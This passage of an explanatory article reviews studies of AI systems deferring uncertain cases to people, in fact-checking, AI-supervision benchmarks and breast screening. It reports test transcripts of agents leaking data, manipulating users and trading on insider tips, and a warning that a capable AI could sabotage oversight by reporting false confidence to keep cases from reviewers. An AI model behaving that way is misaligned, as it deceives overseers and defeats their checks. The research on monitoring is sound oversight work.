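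Clinicians rated cases slightly harder after a deferral (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than without AI (1.17), but they still missed more treatments. So even if Bondi and colleagues are right that people expect a hard case when told the AI has deferred, expecting one doesn't always lead to better decisions.

### How a change in behaviour can erase the gain

The accuracy identity shows what is at stake. Let *h₀* be people's accuracy on the deferred cases when they work without AI, and let *c* be the change in that accuracy once they know the AI has deferred. A simulation based on old answers predicts a gain over the AI alone of d × (h₀ − a), but the real gain is

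d × (h₀ + c − a).

The simulation is therefore wrong by d × c. If people become less accurate, the gain disappears once their accuracy on those cases falls to the AI's level.

Suppose a hospital let Jabbour and colleagues' AI settle the 107 predictions it never withheld and had clinicians decide the other 28. The AI was right on only about 10% of those 28, so *a* is 0.10, and *d* is 28/135, or about 0.21. With clinicians' unaided accuracy of 62%, the simulated gain is

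0.21 × (0.62 − 0.10) ≈ 0.11.

With the 55% they achieved after a deferral, it is

0.21 × (0.55 − 0.10) ≈ 0.09.

Most of the gain remains, but only because the software used the true diagnoses to pick out the AI's mistakes. An AI that had to rely on its own confidence would also defer many cases it would have got right. In the insurance example, the AI would have been right on 55% of the deferred claims. If the same percentage applied here, the simulation would predict a gain of 0.21 × (0.62 − 0.55), or about 1.5 percentage points, but the real gain would be zero. The seven-point drop is itself uncertain, but it shows that a small change can eliminate the gain when the person's advantage over the AI is small.

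People's decisions on the deferred wildlife pictures have little effect on the team's total accuracy. Based on how accurate people were when the AI was right and when it was wrong, they would be right on about 60% of a normal set of deferred pictures, compared with 57.7% for the AI. Since the AI defers only about 1% of pictures, this would add about 0.02 percentage points to the team's accuracy. Even a person who never made a mistake would add less than half a percentage point. The main benefit of the system is the 299 hours it saves each month.

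The identity can also miss an important change because it counts every error equally. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy after a deferral was almost the same as without AI, but they missed more conditions that were present and diagnosed fewer that were absent. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would not notice this change. An insurer could have the same problem if deferral led Ana to refuse more valid claims and pay fewer invalid ones.

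### Effects on later advice

When a system defers on some cases and gives advice on the rest, a deferral can also affect how people respond to later advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) found this effect in an experiment with 455 people, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Participants made each of eight personal finance decisions twice, first on their own and then after hearing from an AI. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when this seemed useful, then showed them "No advice available" on two decisions picked at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

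People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance switched to the AI's recommendation 53% of the time if it had sometimes withheld advice, and 38% if it had always given advice. Everyone else seemed to accept the recommendation less often when the AI had sometimes withheld advice (68% rather than 73%), though that drop alone was not statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people get tired of weighing constant advice. Those who had received less advice did report less mental effort, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about two points of the 15-point difference.

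All the advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting it could not make a decision worse. If the AI were sometimes wrong, greater acceptance could also mean more over-reliance. The clinicians showed no sign of this. They were right on 83% of treatments for conditions with visible scores when the AI deferred on other conditions, and on 81% when it never deferred.

### What a deferral message should contain

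The best-supported advice is to leave out the AI's uncertain prediction, because showing it lowered accuracy in both main experiments. *Should I stay or should I show* (2026) describes another large experiment, by Noti and Chen, in which people estimated risks before criminal trials. Participants did worse when they always saw the algorithm's score than when they saw it only if it was likely to be more accurate than their own estimate. A designer who wants to show predictions on deferred cases should first check that the predictions are right often enough to do more good than harm.

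The message should also tell people that the AI has deferred. Telling them helped with the wildlife pictures, and without this information they would have to guess why they had received a case. When a case involves several questions, the message should name the one that is still open.

The deferral message should make clear that a deferral is not evidence for either answer. "Pneumonia not assessed: the patient may or may not have it" is harder to misread than "the model defers to you". But neither experiment compared wordings, and better wording may not be enough. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had already confirmed what a deferral meant, and they had to rate the likelihood of all three conditions in every case, so they could not skip the one the AI had deferred. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training, which would give people practice with deferred conditions that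 turn out to be present.

People may also need to know what mix of cases to expect. The participants whose accuracy fell in *Too Much of the Same* knew that the AI had deferred every image they saw, but nobody had warned them that the mix might be lopsided. The researchers propose giving such a warning. Even without a message, a list with an unusually high share of cancers may shift radiologists' judgement without their noticing, according to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. A warning could backfire if it made people choose the common answer too readily, and nobody has yet tested one on deferred cases.

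An insurer could test its message before relying on it. It could give handlers a few hundred old claims that the AI would have deferred, randomly attach one of two messages or none, and count wrongly refused and wrongly paid claims separately. To measure the effect of the AI's presence as well, it would need another group of handlers to judge the same claims without hearing about an AI.

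## Checking the output of language models

In the photograph experiment, the AI was about five points more accurate than people. The gap can be wider when developers check whether a language model's output is true or safe. They have long paid people for this, but an AI rater is now often cheaper and more accurate. Two studies tested whether passing the AI's uncertain cases to people still helps. Accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3% in one study and from 68.9% to 69.3% in the other, where the difference was four questions.

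### Fact-checking a chatbot's sentences

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the answer key.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to serve as the AI rater. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and reached a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and used the majority verdict of the rest. Its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority, and this was fairly well calibrated.

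The researchers also had 475 people from Prolific check the sentences, using web searches but no help from the AI rater. Each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority verdicts 80.6%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority, which is still below the AI's 87.7%.)

Jain and colleagues then deferred every sentence on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. There were 280 of these. People's majority verdict was right on 71.3% of them and the AI on 60.5%, so the accuracy identity gives

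d × (h − a) = 280/1,918 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 0.016.

The researchers report 89.3% accuracy, 1.6 points above the AI's 87.7%. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.012) and amounts to about 30 more correct verdicts. People had to check only 15% of the sentences.

The gain depends partly on asking several people. In a later experiment, individual raters working without help were right about 67.3% of the deferred sentences. With one such rater per sentence, the gain would be about one point.

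Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so 1.6 points is a somewhat optimistic estimate. A range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the exact choice was not critical.

The AI's confidence was a much poorer guide to its mistakes than in the photograph experiment, where 22 of its 23 mistakes were among the deferred cases. Here the AI made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences it kept. Even if people had judged every deferred sentence correctly, they could have added only 5.8 points.

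### What to show people on a deferred sentence

In the wildlife and hospital experiments, people did worse when they saw the AI's uncertain prediction. But a fact-checking AI also produces search results, quotations and reasoning, and some of these may be useful even if its verdict is wrong. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help against a group with none, with about 72 people in each group. Three of the groups show the pattern:

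| What people saw | All 280 deferred sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% figure follows from the other numbers in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out because the AI was right on only 60.5% of these sentences. Showing the AI's verdict and confidence without the evidence also caused significant over-reliance.

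People who saw only the search results and evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. They still had to reach a verdict themselves, and a good quotation can help even someone who draws a different conclusion from it. Search results without selected quotations made no significant difference (68.7%), and neither did a "debate" in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not (64.9%). The debate doubled the amount of text, and people may have ignored it.

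The advantage of evidence over no help was significant (p = 0.023), but the other eight comparisons of a kind of help with no help were not. If none of the nine kinds of help had worked, the chance of at least one reaching that level would have been about one in five. A further experiment tested evidence again, with enough ratings per sentence to use majority verdicts. Individual ratings were right on 75.1% of the deferred sentences, and majority verdicts on 84.5%. For majority verdicts, the identity gives a gain of 0.146 × (0.845 − 0.605), or 3.5 points, and the reported total was 91.3%.

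Paying for accuracy did not prevent over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered some participants double pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Without AI help, these people did better on sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% against 61.4%), but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on them.

### Practice replaced the help

Practice may explain some of the two-point difference between 91.3% and 89.3%. The ratings without help came from the first experiment, while the experiment with evidence was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds.

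A final round tested all the conditions at the same time, with raters who by then had more experience of fact-checking. Without help, their individual accuracy on the full set of sentences was 82.7%, compared with 75.1% in the first experiment. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave these totals:

| Help on the deferred sentences | Team accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
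| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display now lowered individual accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). A likely explanation is that the AI's evidence had saved beginners from searching badly, while practised raters could find good evidence themselves. Jain and colleagues conclude that the best form of help changes as people's skills change.

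Passing uncertain cases to people was still useful. Without AI help, practised raters added 2.6 points to the AI's accuracy, more than the beginners had. An employer might therefore gain more from keeping the same raters than from improving the display. However, the larger gain in the final round could have come from practice or from other changes, such as weaker raters dropping out.

### The same idea on nine datasets

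In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for similar gains beyond fact-checking. They gave 1,886 questions from nine datasets to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to 420 people recruited through Prolific who had experience evaluating AI. The model answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers dropped the SimpleQA Verified dataset from the comparison because the model answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to calibrate confidence and set thresholds, then tested both on the other 952.

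| Dataset | Task | People (majority) | AI | Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Looking up facts | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | Reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialist academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
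| Hidden Agenda | Spotting a manipulative assistant | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | Spotting a lying assistant | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All 952 | | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

The inversion column shows the results with a threshold on the AI's confidence alone. This threshold added three correct answers, all on FACTS Search. The best total in the study, 69.3%, came from rules that also used people's confidence. Those rules still use the AI's answer whenever its confidence reaches the threshold. Otherwise, a person's answer counts only if the person is confident enough.

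The study was too small to tell a gain of this size from chance. Xu and colleagues had calculated that they would need 1,500 questions to detect an effect as large as Jain and colleagues', but had only 952 left after setting some aside. They estimate the power of their test at 5.4%, so if the true gain were 0.4 points, the test would detect it about one time in 19, barely more often than it would report a difference where none existed. The result is compatible with either no gain or a useful one.

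### Why deferral added so little

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Passing exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The two parties' overall scores imply that the AI was right and people wrong on about 28% of the questions. Passing questions to people at random would therefore have replaced about three right answers with wrong ones for every mistake it corrected.

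Deferral helped little in Xu and colleagues' study partly because there were few mistakes that people could correct, but more because low confidence did not identify the questions on which people had an advantage. Perfect deferral could have added 8.9 points, but the best rule added less than half a point. In the photograph experiment, a simple threshold added ten of a possible 12.9 points.

The researchers separately examined the questions with the lowest confidence in each dataset, of which 122 were among the test questions. These made up about the same share of the total as Jain and colleagues' deferred sentences, so the two studies are easy to compare:

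| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with low confidence | 14.6% | 12.8% |
| People's majority accuracy on them | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| AI's accuracy on them | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| Effect of deferring all of them | +1.6 points | −0.3 points |

Xu and colleagues' AI was unsure about questions that were hard for everyone. Neither the AI nor the majority of people answered any of the 11 low-confidence questions from Humanity's Last Exam correctly, so deferring them would have wasted people's time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that learned deferral is meant to avoid this.

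Low-confidence questions from FACTS Search were an exception. People's majority answer was right on nine of the 20, compared with six for the AI. This fits Jain and colleagues' result, since being able to search the web and judge the results helps with both tasks. Twenty questions are too few to prove much, but the two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

### Confidence on deception tasks

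The three deception datasets are the closest to the problem of supervising AI, because the AI has to judge from a transcript whether an assistant or agent behaved suspiciously. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring the AI's confidence on 306 transcripts. For each one, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time. Recalibration can't fix this, and using such scores to decide which cases to pass to people is no better than picking cases at random.

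SHADE-Arena contributed most to the problem, because the AI was confidently wrong on about 40% of its transcripts. Some of these apparent mistakes may come from the answer key. Xu and colleagues labelled an agent as deceptive only if it completed its secret task, so an agent that tried to leak data and failed would count as innocent, and an AI that confidently recognised the attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues, who used the same dataset, checked one of the AI's supposed false alarms and found that the transcript did contain the data theft the AI had described.

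Better measures of confidence may also help. Shi and colleagues trained an estimator to predict whether an answer was right from the question, the model's reasoning and the answer. They used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on Xu and colleagues' questions. On SHADE-Arena and Web of Lies, the estimator ranked a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 62% for counting how many of five answers agreed. The result comes from a different model, but it suggests that the information needed to decide which cases to pass to people can exist even when the usual confidence scores don't capture it.

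Xu and colleagues also noticed that people and the AI caught different kinds of deception. In Hidden Agenda, people were better at recognising an assistant that steered a conversation to get a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at recognising suspicious links. This suggests deferring by type of question instead of by confidence. Shi and colleagues tested the idea by giving a language model a written list of such patterns and having it choose between people and an AI. Averaged over the eight datasets in their study, its choices were about one point less accurate than the AI alone. The patterns from Xu and colleagues' study did not seem to hold for these tasks.

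### Suggested answers and split questions

Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to each low-confidence question, with a short explanation of each answer. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly, on which people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. Their accuracy on questions the AI had got wrong rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant increase.

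The researchers call this over-reliance, since people adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time even when its main answer was wrong. Unlike the verdicts in Jain and colleagues' experiment, the suggestions did not make people less accurate on these questions. People had got four in five of them wrong without help, so their accuracy could not fall much. The result is still disappointing for deferral, because a person who agrees with the AI when it is right adds nothing to the team.

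Xu and colleagues also tested passing parts of a question to people. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered them and passed those where its confidence was below 80% to a person. It then combined its own answers with the person's into a final answer. This worked well for looking up a chain of facts. On FACTS Search, the majority answer was right on 11 of the 20 low-confidence questions, compared with nine for people alone and six for the AI. But on graduate-level science, the majority answer was right on only one of 12 questions, while people who saw the whole question got six right.

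The method failed on all 17 questions in the deception tasks because the AI left out the part that mattered when it split them up. In one transcript, a gardening tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the case into ten questions on subjects such as weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, but none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. An AI that decides which parts of a problem to pass on can hide an error even when it isn't uncertain about anything.

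Shi and colleagues revised the method so that the AI stated the purpose of the task and explained how each part related to it. With this change, people's majority verdicts were right on 71.7% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts. However, the AI usually left people little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, for example, it filled in 96% of the parts itself.

### Newer models

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro are well behind the models of late 2026. Shi and colleagues' study used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, though these are no longer the strongest models. Combining people with the AI brought no gain on average, but that average weights a dataset of 58 test questions the same as one of 1,227. When every question counts equally, a threshold based on agreement among five answers raised Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 67.8% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 64.9% to 65.1%,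 but neither gain was significant.

On 240 questions from FACTS Search, the same people were paired with both models, which gives a rare view of how the gain changes with a better AI:

| | Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| People alone | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Inversion | 85.0% | 88.3% |

People raised the weaker AI's accuracy by almost four points but slightly lowered the stronger AI's. A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes for people to correct, so it must defer more selectively to keep them from replacing right answers with wrong ones.

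However, average accuracy doesn't determine how much deferral helps. Jain and colleagues' AI was about seven points more accurate than people, and deferral added 1.6 points. Gemini and people were almost equally accurate across all of Shi and colleagues' test questions, yet deferral added only 0.2 points. The threshold passed just 54 of the 3,163 questions to people, and these included 15 of the 418 Gemini mistakes that people could have corrected.

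Agreement among several answers shows how consistent a model is, so a model that repeats the same mistake looks certain. Some of Shi and colleagues' questions asked whether a household robot should refuse an unsafe instruction. On 39 of these, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, although people answered correctly.

If AI becomes more accurate but no better at recognising its mistakes, deferring to people should help less, since deferral can add at most five percentage points to the accuracy of an AI that is right 95% of the time. More accurate confidence estimates could offset some of this by concentrating the remaining mistakes in the deferred cases. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that AI has surpassed human experts on many well-defined tasks but that people are still better calibrated. If so, people could remain useful for some time, but AI will often fail to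 defer to them when it should.

### Help that spreads the AI's mistakes

Shi and colleagues also gave people the AI's three most likely answers, in random order and without its confidence. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But their accuracy on questions that Sonnet got wrong, where a deferral system would need their help, fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The revised method of splitting questions had a similar effect on questions that Gemini got wrong, where accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. It's unclear from the study's records whether people were assigned to these conditions at random, so some of the difference may reflect who took part.

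One example involves a trading agent that bought shares after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. The question was whether the report was deceptive, and according to the answer key it was not. Three people working alone all answered correctly. Three others saw the AI's suggestions, which favoured "deceptive", and all of them chose that answer, although they were less confident than the first three. The AI's confidence was low enough for a threshold to pass this case to a person, but that would have corrected the mistake only if the person worked without seeing the suggestions.

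These results fit Jain and colleagues' finding that verdicts and reasoning cause over-reliance. Shi and colleagues consider evidence without a verdict a promising starting point, but they did not test it. They suggest also trying it on confidently wrong answers, although an AI with a confidence threshold would never pass those to people.

### Who the people were

None of these studies used subject-matter experts. This matters most for graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, where a specialist might correct mistakes that a Prolific participant could not recognise. Xu and colleagues also allowed participants to use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Some "people alone" answers may therefore contain a chatbot's mistakes, which would make people look less useful as partners for an AI.

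The choice of questions also affects the results. Xu and colleagues looked for datasets on which AI far outperformed ordinary people, which partly explains the 19-point gap. Shi and colleagues instead required a screening model to score below 70%, which left more room for people to help. Jain and colleagues' sentences came from ordinary chatbot use, so their 1.6-point gain is the best guide to a real workload, at least for fact-checking with a model of that generation.

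Experts do not always catch an AI's mistakes either. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They changed only 17% of their own ratings when the AI was right and 21% when it was wrong. The experts could see the AI's ratings, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would judge deferred cases without an AI rating.

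### Limiting the mistakes nobody sees

A developer may care less about average accuracy than about how many errors get through without review. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a way to limit them. The developer calibrates the model's stated confidence on questions with known answers, then picks a threshold using a statistical bound on the error rate among the answers the AI keeps. That error rate is

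risk = wrong answers kept / all answers kept.

The rate of unreviewed mistakes for Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was about 7.6% (125/1,638). If the developer could tolerate only 5%, the AI would have to defer more sentences. But people were less accurate than the AI on sentences where its confidence was high, so deferring many more would lower the team's overall accuracy. The threshold that minimizes total mistakes can therefore differ from the one that keeps unreviewed mistakes within a limit.

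Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied systems in which one AI writes an answer and another checks it over several rounds. They tested simple rules that released an answer after the checker gave consistently high scores. These rules either broke a 5% error limit or released at most 1.30% of answers without human review. Their own method reduces later expert work, but it first needs experts to judge a sample of outputs before deployment. It uses those judgments to set the score threshold and the number of attempts.

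### Supervising AI with AI

Developers use human judgments to train language models and to test whether they are safe. As model output gets longer and harder to evaluate, people need help judging it, a problem researchers call scalable or amplified oversight. If people who receive AI help repeat the AI's mistakes, their judgments may reward a model for output that only looks good. Deferral is a way to use people's limited time on cases where they can still correct the AI.

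Inversion is risky because the AI also decides which cases people never see. Two models may share the same blind spot, so that one confidently approves the other's mistake. Jain and colleagues also warn that a more capable AI might deliberately sabotage the rating process. It could do so by reporting high confidence in certain cases to keep people from seeing them. People can partly guard against these problems by also checking a random sample of the cases the AI keeps. A 5% sample of the fact-checker's kept sentences would contain about 82 sentences and six mistakes, enough to show that errors were getting through but not to find most of them.

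Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary even if AI becomes better at factual questions, because people are by definition the authority on what people want. This is convincing for a person's own preferences, but a paid rater usually has to judge what someone else would want. The task in one of Shi and colleagues' datasets was to pick which of two chatbot replies the original user had preferred. On the test questions, the raters' majority answer was right 46.1% of the time and Sonnet's answer 53.4%. Being human did not by itself give the raters an advantage, though they had not seen the earlier conversation, which may explain some of their difficulty.

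It is also unclear how much developers rely on such methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable-oversight protocols in production. Judging finished output may also not be enough for AI that takes actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents while they work, because some actions are difficult or impossible to undo.

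## Breast screening: letting the AI settle the clear cases

Medicine has come closest to inversion in breast screening. Nearly all screening mammograms (breast X-rays) are normal, and an AI can recognise many of the normal ones with high confidence. If it cleared those on its own, radiologists would have to read only the rest. Researchers simulated this on old scans before trying more cautious versions in working screening programmes.

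### Double reading and the ways to add AI

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read four images of each woman's breasts. If either finds something suspicious, they both discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound and sometimes a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women through this process. Of every 1,000 women, the programme recalled about 42 and found cancer in about six.

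In the UK, the second reader of a scan can see the first reader's opinion, and a third may settle disagreements, while in the US one radiologist usually reads each scan. Double reading is hard to sustain in several countries because experienced breast radiologists are scarce, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Double reading also misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Missed cancers that are diagnosed before the next screening round are called interval cancers.

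An AI can join this process in several ways:

| What the AI does | Who reads a scan it considers low-risk | Inversion? |
|---|---|---|
| Clears low-risk scans | Nobody | Yes |
| Ranks scans, so that risky ones get more readers | One radiologist | No |
| Warns a reader who has passed a suspicious scan | Two radiologists | No |
| Takes the second reader's place | One radiologist | No |

Ranking resembles inversion because the AI assesses each scan first and its output determines how much human attention the scan gets. But a person still judges every scan, so the AI never settles a case alone. The warning is a form of AI advice that the person sees only after judging the scan.

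### Two simulations on old scans

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated inversion with an AI made by Vara, the Berlin company that employed several of them. The AI scored each scan from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looked. It classed scans below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. It passed the scans in between to a radiologist without showing its own assessment.

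The researchers tested the system on 82,851 scans from two German sites whose data was not used to train the AI. They compared it with one radiologist's original decisions on sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared).

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Inversion | 89.8% | 94.3% |

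The AI and radiologist together did better than either alone on both measures (complementarity), even though the AI alone was worse than the radiologist on both. The AI was better than radiologists on the scans it scored at either end of its scale, and it correctly cleared 63% of all scans.

When the researchers loosened the threshold for "normal" so that the AI cleared 74% of scans instead of 45%, with the upper threshold unchanged, specificity rose from 93.3% to 95.2% and sensitivity fell from 91.0% to 88.3%. Clearing more scans therefore reduced false alarms and work but missed more cancers. The gain in sensitivity came from the upper threshold, where the AI caught cancers that a radiologist had judged normal.

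The test data contained only cancers that screening had found, so a sensitivity of 100% means finding every cancer that two radiologists and a consensus conference had found. Finding a cancer they had missed could not raise the AI's score. The study also used a single radiologist as the comparison, rather than the two usual in Germany.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) compared a system called CoDoC with full double reading. CoDoC, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, is a simple form of learned deferral that can be added to an existing AI without retraining it. Its only input for a scan is the AI's score, and it is trained on past cases to identify the scores at which clinicians do better than the AI.

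Suppose a programme gives sensitivity a weight of λ and specificity a weight of 1 − λ. When the AI would call a scan normal, deferring it gains the cancers that clinicians catch and costs the false alarms that they raise. The best rule for a score z is therefore to defer if

λ × P(z and clinician says "cancer" | cancer) > (1 − λ) × P(z and clinician says "cancer" | no cancer).

The same rule applies in reverse when the AI would call the scan suspicious. CoDoC estimates these probabilities from past cases and smooths them, because those cases may include few cancers. One American dataset had only 26, and smoothing worked better there than a direct search for the best thresholds. On the much larger British dataset, the two methods did equally well.

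The British test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

These sensitivities are lower than Leibig and colleagues' because they include cancers found up to three years after the scan. With the setting for fewer false alarms, recalls would fall from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women and readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. In their summary, the researchers claim a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the specificities above imply about 20%.

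The researchers also tried CoDoC with five commercial AIs that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and it improved only three. For the two strongest AIs, CoDoC could add almost nothing even when the researchers fitted its rule directly to the test cases. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before building a deferral system.

Both studies combined the AI's answers with decisions that radiologists had already made, as Fügener and colleagues did with photographs. Google DeepMind (2023) described CoDoC's medical settings as hypothetical.

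### Three studies in working programmes

Three later studies used AI as women came for screening. Eisemann and colleagues ran PRAIM at 12 German sites. MASAI was a Swedish randomised trial, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. AITIC took place in Córdoba, Spain, and *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) summarises its results.

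| | PRAIM | MASAI | AITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers for a low-risk scan under the AI strategy | Two | One | None |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 | 7.3 and 6.3 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, with AI and without | 37 and 38 | 22 and 20 | 55 and 48 |
| Reduction in readings | Not measured | 44% | 64% |

The MASAI recall rates come from an interim analysis, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, of the first 80,033 women. The programmes differ in whom they invite and how readily they recall women, so comparisons are useful only within each study.

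### Germany: two readers and a "normal" tag

PRAIM used a later version of Vara's AI, but the software's decisions were no longer final. It tagged about 57% of scans as normal in the radiologists' worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it displayed a warning only if a radiologist had judged the scan unsuspicious.

Radiologists decided scan by scan whether to use the AI software, and a scan belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used it. They could see the tag before they chose. Some radiologists read the tagged scans in the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult scans. The control group therefore had more than its share of suspicious scans.

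Before any correction, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues then weighted the data so that the groups had a similar mix of readers and AI predictions, which changed the rates to 6.7 and 5.7. The weighted rate was 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Several alternative analyses gave nearly the same figure, but a result that depends this much on a correction is less secure than one from a randomised trial.

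The warnings account for much of the increase. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts. These cells may never become dangerous, so finding them can lead to unnecessary treatment.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened under inversion, with nobody reading the tagged scans. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls to 33 per 1,000, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. That increase came from the AI's warnings, which a programme can use without clearing any scans. A fairer test of clearing scans is to compare AI support with and without human readers on the tagged scans. In the AI group, those readers found 20 of the 1,679 cancers, so about 1.2% of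 the cancers would have been missed without them.

Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 tagged scans, or about one in 5,800. The true number is higher, because this count leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. Eisemann and colleagues expect that counting those will take two to three years of follow-up.

The tag may also have affected what radiologists found. Among tagged scans, they found 0.23 cancers per 1,000 in the control group and 0.13 in the AI group, where at least one reader had used the software that showed the tag. With only 45 cancers and no random assignment, the difference could have other causes. The radiologists in the AI group also recalled slightly more of these women (1.2% against 1.1%), which we would not expect if the tag had made them careless. But if the tag did make cancers easier to overlook, showing it to readers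 makes them a weaker safeguard.

### Sweden: one reader instead of two

The MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

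The main question was whether interval cancers would increase. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12% reduction that was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the method narrowly passed.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, with specificity at 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those and the interval cancers:

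6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%.

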